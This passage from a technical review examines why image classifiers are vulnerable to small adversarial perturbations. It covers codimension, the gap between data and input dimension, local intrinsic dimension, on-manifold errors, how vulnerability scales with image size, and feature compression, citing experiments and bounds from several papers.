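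where $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. For a fixed number of images, the share shrinks to nothing as the codimension $D-k$ grows. The reason is that most of the expansion's volume lies close to its outer edge, at a distance of nearly $\epsilon$ from the data. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ reaches that far only directly above the image at its centre.

For a flat 20-dimensional sheet with sides of length $\epsilon$ in the CIFAR-10 space, about ten million images in a regular grid are enough to put every point of the sheet within $\epsilon$ of an image. Covering the sheet's expansion takes more than $10^{26}$ balls of radius $\epsilon$.

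This huge number depends on the balls being exactly as wide as the expansion. If we train with balls 10% wider, each ball reaches the outer edge of the expansion above every point of the sheet within $0.46\epsilon$ of the ball's centre. A grid of about $6 \times 10^{13}$ images is then enough for any input dimension, ignoring the sheet's edges. That is still far too many to collect, but the number is now large because of the 20 dimensions of the data, not the codimension. The bound also allows the classifier to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas real networks extrapolate.

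A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, extrapolates well in this setting. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for two parallel flat sheets, the ball method needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many images as this classifier, or 1,024 times as many when $k$ is 20. As a point moves straight off one sheet, its distance to every image on that sheet increases, but the nearest of them remains closer than any image on the other sheet until the point is about halfway across.

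Their experiments used artificial data to which they could add unused dimensions. One dataset consisted of two concentric circles with 1,000 training points on each. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, while a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled nearly all of the resulting adversarial examples. The other dataset consisted of two square sheets a distance of 2 apart. Even after adversarial training with a budget of 1, attacks within that budget succeeded, and the perturbation they needed shrank as unused dimensions were added. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 450.

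Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the perturbations that a single-step gradient attack produced on the circles. Most pointed almost straight off the data. But when nearly all directions lead off the data, a random direction often does too. The last column below gives the calculated share of random directions that point almost straight off the data.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of straight off the data | Random directions within 10° |
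|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

When few input dimensions are unused, the attack points off the data clearly more often than chance would predict. At codimension 500 it does so slightly less often than chance, so the angle alone is not evidence that the unused directions are especially sensitive.

The results on real images are weaker. On MNIST digits, nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.5, while a well-known adversarially trained network fell to 0%. But changes of that size can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can truly be that robust. The 78% was measured using attacks that targeted the network, and attacks designed for nearest neighbours did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), brings the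 idea into adversarial training by using Voronoi cells, the regions closer to one training image than to any other. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 were competitive at the time.

### The dimension gap in trained networks

In the linear example, vulnerability comes from leftover starting weights, and longer training with a penalty on large weights would remove it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that a network can be vulnerable even after training has fully converged. They study two-layer networks and clustered data. Within a cluster, the data vary in $d$ directions, but each cluster as a whole also has a small random shift in all $D$ directions.

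The network learns to respond to this faint shift because it helps tell the clusters apart. An attacker can add the shifts of the opposite class to an image without changing anything that matters to a person. Haldar and colleagues prove that the network labels new data correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as $D$ grows, but that such an attack still succeeds with high probability.

Their bounds on the perturbation match the pattern in the linear example. As the gap $D-d$ grows, the bound on the L2 length levels off, while the bound on the change per value falls towards zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{D-d}$. For perturbations along the data, the bound on the change per value doesn't vanish. These are upper bounds on the size needed, so smaller perturbations may also work.

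Simulations agreed with the theory. With $d$ fixed at 100, raising $D$ made networks easier to fool, and a smaller part of each unconstrained attack lay along the data. With $D$ fixed at 2,000, raising $d$ made the networks more robust.

Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits to widen the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space without adding information. A border three pixels wide raises the input dimension from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distances between images unchanged. As the borders grew, smaller attacks were enough to lower a network's accuracy, and the L2 size an attack needed levelled off, as predicted. Clothing images from Fashion-MNIST gave the same pattern when attacks were measured by the change to each pixel value.

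They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. From 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, the input dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while a two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate of the data dimension rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. All the networks were about 99% accurate on unaltered photographs, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to changes of a given size to each input value. The border experiment better isolates the effect of the gap between input and data dimension, because resizing a photograph also changes its detail and how a network processes it.

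### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite studies in which discarding all but the directions in which photographs vary most did not make networks more robust. They conclude that the discarded directions can't be the only source of vulnerability, and they examine directions in which the data vary a little and which carry useful information.

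One example is a classifier that distinguishes birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most of them, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects. The presence of a beak separates the rest, although this feature varies much less. A classifier that relies almost entirely on wing length, and only slightly on the beak, can classify every training example correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to some of them.

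Gradient descent tends to produce such a classifier because it uses one step size for every direction. The loss curves most sharply in the directions with the most variance, so the steps have to be small enough for those, and progress in the flatter directions is slow. For logistic regression and a linear network with two layers, the preprint gives a number of steps in the low-variance directions proportional to

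$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{high}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}}\right)^2,$$

where the two values of $\sigma$ are the standard deviations in high- and low-variance directions. A feature with a tenth of the spread takes about a hundred times as many steps. The training loss can be close to zero long before the boundary reaches its most robust position.

The obvious test is to train for longer. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the training set), but robust accuracy kept rising as training continued to 1,000. It rose faster with a second-order method, which takes longer steps in flat directions. With that method and a perturbation budget of 0.3 per pixel, robust accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for up to 4,000 epochs with a first-order method reached about 60% with a budget of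 8/255.

A figure of 60% without adversarial training would beat the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But the preprint's main experiments attacked the networks only with projected gradient descent, which can fail when a network's confidence in its predictions is close to 1. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, explains that as the confidence in the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the usual loss approaches 0, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly 0. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient vanished for almost every input value, and dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

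Very long training creates these conditions. Once a network gets every example right, it can keep reducing the loss by enlarging its weights, and *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) warns that weights that grow endlessly may make gradients vanish. Some of the measured robustness could therefore be an artefact of vanishing gradients. Rescaling the scores or running AutoAttack on these networks would show whether it is, and until then the 60% is weak evidence. The published 2026 version by Haldar et al. still claims that longer training improves robustness.

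Both papers explain the success of adversarial training in a similar way. Attacks of size up to $\epsilon$ add variation of about $\epsilon$ in every direction, including directions where photographs hardly vary. The altered training set then has the full input dimension, so gradient descent can learn from directions it would otherwise neglect.

### Local intrinsic dimension

A separate line of work blames the dimension of the data itself. The local intrinsic dimension at a point describes how quickly the number of nearby data points grows with distance. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$, it is

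$$\lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

On an evenly covered $m$-dimensional surface, $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the limit is $m$.

Amsaleg and colleagues argued in 2017, and with further theory in 2020, that vulnerability increases with local intrinsic dimension. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) describes their result in terms of neighbour ranks. An attacker moves a point so that a distant neighbour becomes a close one. As the local intrinsic dimension grows, the movement needed, relative to the original distances, gets smaller and varies less from case to case.

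A rough calculation shows why. In $m$ dimensions, the 100th neighbour is about $100^{1/m}$ times as far away as the first, which is 10 times as far in two dimensions but only 1.26 times in 20. Suppose the two neighbours lie in perpendicular directions and the attacker moves straight towards the farther one until both are equally close. The attacker must cover about 50% of the original distance to the farther neighbour when $m$ is 2, 18% when $m$ is 20 and 4% when $m$ is 100.

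This dependence is the opposite of the one in the dimension-gap simulations, where more data dimensions made networks more robust. The two results needn't conflict, because the neighbour argument concerns distances between data points, while the simulations concern a network's response to directions in which the data don't vary. For photographs, with a data dimension of 20 or 30, the neighbour argument still requires a move of 13 to 18% of the distance in this simplified case. The argument therefore seems more relevant to searching for similar images than to the tiny perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers.

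In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimensionality from a network's activations at each layer and used the estimates to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. The detector failed in later evaluations. For example, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Lu, Chen and Yu showed that it failed on adversarial examples made on a different network.

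### Adversarial examples along the data

The main objection to the codimension account is that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. In the two-spheres dataset studied by Gilmer and colleagues, the attack found errors while staying on the spheres. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) showed that such errors also exist for more realistic images.

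They used images of handwritten characters, clothing, faces, and synthetic letters in 1,000 fonts. For the synthetic letters, they knew exactly how each image arose from a font and a few numbers for shift, shear, scale and rotation. For the other sets, they trained a generator for each class to produce similar images from a short list of numbers. Their on-data attack slightly changed these numbers, rather than the pixels, and checked whether the classifier mislabeled the resulting image. A successful attack might rotate a letter, remove the tail of an 8 or take the collar off a pullover. Each generator made images of only one class, which was meant to keep the correct label the same, although some of the images looked unrealistic.

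A classifier can fail under a small change to its input even when the attacker can use only the directions in which the data vary, so the other directions can't cause those failures.

Much of the defenders' reply comes from the same experiments. On-data adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they became rarer as the training set grew and the classifier made fewer errors on new images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that they are ordinary generalization errors that an attacker finds by searching. The success of ordinary attacks barely changed as the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, as one would expect if these attacks use directions that the data leave undetermined.

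Training with on-data attacks improved accuracy on new images, while training with ordinary attacks improved robustness but made the task harder to learn. On the artificial letters, a network trained with ordinary attacks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach its usual accuracy. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* reports the same division between on-data and off-data examples.

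Stutz and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data almost at right angles. For handwritten characters, they approximated the data around each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The result shows that ordinary attacks don't follow the data, but it is weaker support than it seems. In 784 dimensions, a random perturbation has about 97% of its length outside any such space, so an attack unrelated to the data would give nearly the same measurement.

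The defenders' reply therefore rests mainly on the effect of training data. It narrows the codimension account to the small, noise-like perturbations that ordinary attacks find and leaves on-data errors to the theory of generalization. This distinction is also less clear for photographs than for artificial letters, because photographs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, with no obvious point at which a direction stops belonging to the data.

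### From free directions to high-dimensional class regions

The codimension account could explain why ordinary networks have such high-dimensional class regions. Training examples determine where a region lies along the data but do not limit how far it extends in other directions. In the linear example, if scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way, the classifier is more than 90% confident in "cat" wherever $s$ exceeds about 2.2. That set is a half-space, and it extends without limit in $D-1$ directions.

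In this account, the weights that bring the boundary close to photographs also bring the class region close to most static. The distance from an image with a score of 0 to the region is 2.2 divided by the length of the full weight vector, or only 0.39 when the unused weights are 0.1.

But high dimension and vulnerability then both result from the same freedom, and vulnerability can change while the dimension stays high. If all the unused weights are 0, the region is still half of the space and extends in just as many directions, but the boundary is as far from the images as it can be. Samples that start from static would have a participation ratio (PR) of nearly 3,072 whether or not the unused weights are 0, but the distance from static rises from 0.39 to 2.2 when they are.

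The same holds for a network that projects each image onto 20 data directions and ignores the rest. Its class regions extend across the entire cube in the other 3,052 directions because changes in those directions don't affect its output, so no perturbation there can fool it. The dimension of a class region doesn't show whether the region extends in a direction because the network ignores that direction, which is harmless, or because the network responds to it in a way that training never corrected.

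Codimension explains the low-dimensional regions of robust networks less well. As noted earlier, adversarial training changes a network's behaviour even on static, which is far from the photographs it trains on. If codimension were the whole explanation, training should add no constraints there, and the network's regions could extend in as many directions as before. Explaining the drop in dimension requires knowing how a network extrapolates from the neighbourhood of photographs to the rest of the cube, which codimension alone doesn't determine.

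## How vulnerability changes with image size

A 64 × 64 photograph of a plate of food has 12,288 colour values, and the same photograph at 400 × 400 pixels has 480,000. If the larger version is easier to attack, the extra dimensions may be the cause. Whether it is easier to attack depends partly on how we measure the attack.

### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the best attack raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. This moves the score by

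$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_D|) = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score moves by only about $\epsilon\,\|w\|_2$.

Suppose the weights are random with variance $1/D$ and the input values have variance 1. The score is then typically about 1 in size for any $D$. A coordinated change of 0.01 per value moves the score by 0.44 when $D$ is 3,072 and by 3.1 when $D$ is 150,528. A change of 0.01 per value with random signs moves it by about 0.01 in both cases.

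*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) credits this explanation to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $D$. That prediction ignores that typical weights shrink as $D$ grows. When this shrinkage is included, vulnerability grows in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$.

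A similar factor appears for attacks measured by L2 length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to attacks by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{D}$. Only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of a random perturbation's length lies along the weight vector, so on CIFAR-10 random noise must be roughly 55 times as long as an attack to have the same effect.

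### Gradients before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the linear calculation to deep networks at initialization, when the weights are still the random numbers from which training starts. They assume that each unit in the network is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, and that half of the units output 0 for any given image. The gradient of an output $f$ with respect to one input value then follows in four steps:

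1. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network from that input to $f$. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if one of its units outputs 0.
2. The usual starting weights have mean 0 and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. The contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up.
3. Each unit on a path multiplies the mean square by $2/n$ for its weight and by $1/2$ for the chance that it is active, which makes $1/n$.
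4. With one hidden layer of $m$ units, $m$ paths lead from each input to the output. Each contributes $\frac{1}{D} \times \frac{1}{m}$, so the total is $1/D$ whatever $m$ is.

Each of the $D$ entries of the gradient therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$, and

$$\|\nabla f\|_1 \propto D \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} = \sqrt{D}, \qquad \|\nabla f\|_2 \approx 1.$$

The widths of further layers cancel in the same way. The result also holds for convolutional networks, in which each unit receives only a small patch of values. We can show this with a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, picking one incoming connection at random at every unit. The walk has to end at one of the $D$ inputs, so the probabilities of ending at each input add up to 1 and average $1/D$. These probabilities are the same sums as in step 4.

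For small changes, an attack that can change each value by up to $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, which grows as $\sqrt{D}$ for an image with $D$ values. The gradient's L2 norm doesn't grow with $D$, so an attack of fixed L2 length is no more effective on larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue for holding the change per value fixed, because the perturbation's L2 length then grows as $\sqrt{D}$, in proportion to the image's.

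### Training on enlarged images

The assumptions about random weights fail once training begins, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew as $\sqrt{D}$. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attacks of 0.08% of the pixel range, although accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

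Copying pixels adds directions in which the data never vary. At 256 × 256, each original value appears 64 times, and real images vary in only 3,072 of the 196,608 dimensions. A network could ignore differences between the 64 copies by averaging them, but ordinary training does little to correct the network's random initial response to those differences, as the codimension account predicts.

Adversarial training exposes a network to differences between copies of the same pixel. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this training stronger, vulnerability depended less on image size, and eventually not at all. Accuracy, however, began to fall at about the point where the dependence disappeared. Networks at all four sizes achieved the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32.

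Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assembled about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, sorted them into 12 classes and made smaller versions. Vulnerability rose with image size, much as before, but adversarial training reached a far better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the smaller versions. The full-size photographs contained more real detail for the networks to learn from.

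Vulnerability also depends on the network's design. A layer that averages $n$ values gives each a weight of $1/n$, which is smaller than a typical random weight of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In tests with 20 CIFAR-10 networks per design, those with averaging layers were more robust than the others, though less so than the theory predicted.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that this gap grew as $\sqrt{D}$. They suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial behaviour away from the training examples. In their experiments, training beyond the point of lowest training loss severely damaged robustness, whereas Haldar et al. report that much longer training improves it. The two results may be compatible, because at least some of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks used batch normalization, which Haldar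 et al. found suppresses the gains from longer training.

### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues also tested networks on enlarged MNIST digits. They proved that doubling a digit's width doubles the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. Any classifier for small digits can be turned into one for large digits by first averaging each block of copied pixels. If each block has $b \times b$ pixels, averaging shrinks any perturbation to at most $1/b$ of its L2 length, so the attacker needs one at least $b$ times as long. Conversely, copying the pixels of an attack on a small digit makes the attack exactly $b$ times as long.

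Ordinary networks trained on enlarged digits were much easier to fool with L2 attacks than one trained on the originals, although Shafahi and colleagues had changed only the fully connected layer to fit the new size. After adversarial training, the tolerable perturbation doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. The researchers therefore attribute the ordinary networks' growing vulnerability to the training process.

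Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Input dimension can't explain this difference, because it is almost the same for both tasks. They suggest that the less concentrated distribution of CIFAR-10 images lowers the limit on robustness for every classifier, but their bound for photographs is too weak to confirm this.

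### Photographs at four sizes

Copying pixels is an artificial way to add dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the June 2026 study that measured the volume of image classes, instead shrinks large images. For their attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the same three collections: VegSeed (4,500 photographs in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs in 30 classes) and ResynthDB (17,411 pictures from ten generators). They made versions at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side.

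At each size they trained four kinds of network. Three were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50. The fourth was CLIP's image encoder, left unchanged, with a small trainable classifier on top. Each kind came in four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one that compressed images as JPEG files before classifying them, and one that removed noise from them. With three collections and four sizes, this made 192 networks, each used with images of only one size.

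The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed, with no practical limit on distance. The researchers recorded the mean squared error per value for each image and found the level at which 90% of attacks on correctly labelled images succeeded. The table shows this level, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size.

| Collection | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Reduction from 64 to 400 |
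|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 | 22 times |

On Food-30, an error of 315 millionths corresponds to a typical change of about 4.5 of the 255 steps in an image file, and 56.6 millionths to about 1.9 steps. At every image size, the most robust network on Food-30 was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For the other two collections, the most robust kind of network changed with size, so their rows don't follow a single design.

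Undefended networks failed under much smaller changes. At 400 × 400 on ResynthDB, all four had a 90% level below one millionth. Rounding colour values to whole steps causes a mean squared error of about 1.3 millionths, so saving the altered pictures as ordinary image files might undo many of these attacks.

### Error per value or total distance

These results show that attacks on larger images need less change per value. The total L2 distance can still be greater, because a larger image has more values to change. The study doesn't report L2 distances, but multiplying the published errors by $D$ and taking the square root gives them. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the distance rises from 2.0 to 5.2 as the image grows, so the larger photographs are harder to attack by this measure.

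Two predictions help interpret that rise. Enlarging a low-resolution attack together with its image keeps the mean squared error constant, so the L2 distance grows in proportion to the image's width. If the images are spread evenly enough, concentration of measure instead guarantees an attack within a fixed L2 distance, whatever the dimension $D$. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to $1/D$, or by a factor of 39 between 64 and 400 pixels a side.

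The table compares both predictions with L2 distances calculated for adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

| Pixels a side | Constant error per value | Constant L2 distance | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 0.32 |

(The predictions start from the Food-30 value at 64 pixels.)

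All 16 combinations of network and defence on Food-30 fall between the two predictions. On ResynthDB, the distance for the ResNet-50 drops even though concentration of measure predicts no drop. As the images there grow from 64 to 400 pixels, the L2 distance rises in all eight cases with EfficientNet or CLIP, but with MobileNet or ResNet-50 it falls in seven of eight and stays almost the same in the other. All these networks classify the same pictures in the same space, so dimension alone can't determine the trend.

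The constant-L2 prediction follows from concentration of measure, but it would also follow if a network's gradient kept the L2 norm it has before training. We therefore couldn't tell from data close to that prediction whether the space or the network was responsible.

A system could meet the constant-error prediction, by contrast, if it shrank each 400 × 400 photograph to 64 × 64 by averaging and then used the robust 64 × 64 network. Averaging can't increase a perturbation's mean squared error, so this system should withstand an L2 distance of about 12, more than twice what the network trained at 400 × 400 withstood. It might be less accurate on unaltered photographs, since the smaller images lack detail, but the larger input space doesn't prevent this level of robustness.

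The adversarial training may also have favoured small images. It used at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01, and stopped each attack once the label changed. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2.0 at any image size. Matching the change per value at 400 × 400 would have required a limit of 12.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues held the change per value constant when they compared sizes, which could be why strong adversarial training removed the dependence on size only in their experiment.

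CLIP partly controls for the network's input size, because its encoder receives every image at 224 × 224 pixels. On Food-30, the error needed to fool undefended CLIP still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the original images grew, which the number of values entering the encoder can't explain. An attacker who starts with a 64 × 64 image can add only coarse patterns, because enlarging the image smooths the attacker's changes, while a larger original allows finer patterns.

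Shrinking an image also removes information. A network trained on larger photographs can rely on fine textures that the smaller versions lack and that small changes can alter. This probably matters most for ResynthDB, where the network must recognise which program made a picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that weak cues amplify the effect of size, and they leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are mainly responsible.

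### Reaching a chosen class

The same study measured how much more an attacker must change an image to produce a particular wrong label than to produce any wrong label. The table gives the mean squared error for a targeted attack divided by that for an untargeted one, again at 90% success on the most robust networks. "Hardest" means the target class that required the largest change.

| Collection | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
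|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

The square roots of these ratios are ratios of distances. Even the class hardest to reach was at most about 2.5 times as far away as the nearest wrong class, and the researchers found no pair of classes for which targeted attacks were practically impossible. This is direct evidence that the regions of all classes come fairly close to most real images. It doesn't depend on searches that start from noise or on any estimate of dimension.

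Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the bound by Shafahi and colleagues to targeted attacks. They assume that every class region fills at least a fixed share $V_0$ of the cube, whatever the dimension. By the earlier argument about expanding small regions, extending the guarantee to a chosen class adds only a fixed L2 distance, about 1.04 for 30 equal regions. If the permitted error per value stays fixed, the total permitted distance grows as $\sqrt{D}$, so the extra distance becomes negligible.

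The researchers say the experiments are consistent with this, because the extra mean squared error shrank as images grew. In L2 distance, however, the average extra perturbation on Food-30 rose from about 1.7 to 3.2. The ratios for ResynthDB also ended no lower than they began. Since the theorem requires a bounded density, which these image classes don't appear to have, the experiments can't confirm it as an explanation. The finding that targeted attacks need only moderately larger perturbations doesn't depend on the theorem.

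### Compressed features

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. It argues that a network may base its decision on only a few of the features that distinguish the classes, so an attacker only has to change those few. This can reduce the network's robustness to $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the best possible. The idea goes back to *Trust but Verify* (2019), which treats compression as a projection from many dimensions to few, where a small change to the input can move the compressed result into another class.

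Their simplest example has $D$ training points in $D$ dimensions. Each point has its own label, and all its coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Any two points are about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point withstands perturbations of almost half that length, or about 39 when $D$ is 3,072.

Suppose a linear network's score for each class is exactly 1 on that class's training point and 0 on all the others. The score for the class of a point $A$ is then 0 on the other $D-1$ points and, because the network is linear, on every linear combination of them. These combinations fill all but one dimension of the space, so the score can depend only on the direction perpendicular to them.

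The point $A$ lies about 55 from the origin, but its component in that direction is a normally distributed number, typically about 1 in size. An attacker can cancel that component with a short perturbation and raise another class's score to 1 with a second one. By the formula in the proof, the combined perturbation has a root-mean-square length of 2 for any $D$. The nearest-point classifier withstands perturbations about 20 times as long.

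Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the direction of the gradient than to its size. In the example, let $\theta$ be the angle between the line joining two training points and the gradient of the difference between their scores. The distance from either point to the boundary between their two classes is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{2}\cos\theta.$$

If the gradient points straight from one training point to the other, the distance to the boundary is 39. If the gradient is at an angle of 88.5° to that line, the distance is only about 1. The boundary still passes halfway between the points, but it is tilted, as in the codimension example.

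This proof depends heavily on the requirement that scores be exactly 0 and 1, although a correct classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score. With a constant added to each score, a linear network can implement the nearest-point rule. Linear networks can therefore be robust on these data, and the fragility comes from the particular solution. Gao and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that it simplifies the analysis and that its predictions match networks trained in practice.

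The number of examples also matters. With $N < D$ points, the part of $A$ perpendicular to all the other points has length about $\sqrt{D-N+1}$. For 1,536 points in 3,072 dimensions this is about 39, so a linear network that uses all of this part needn't be fragile in the same way. Gao and colleagues extend their analysis to deeper networks, nonlinear networks and numbers of examples that grow exponentially with $D$, under different assumptions about weights and data.

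Their 2026 conference version reports that the theory closely matches numerical experiments with trained networks, including ones for ImageNet. A short version has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026). The caution seems right, because random starting weights can produce the same $\sqrt{D}$ growth in vulnerability, so matching that growth in experiments wouldn't by itself show that compression causes it.

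The comparison does help to distinguish the network's effect on robustness from the effect of dimension. The nearest-point classifier in the example also withstands random noise whose length is about $\sqrt{D}$ times that of the shortest successful attack. The gap that Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard found therefore exists even for a very robust classifier, so it can't explain why a network is fragile. Both classifiers are tested on the same points in the same number of dimensions, but only the network fails under a perturbation of length 2.
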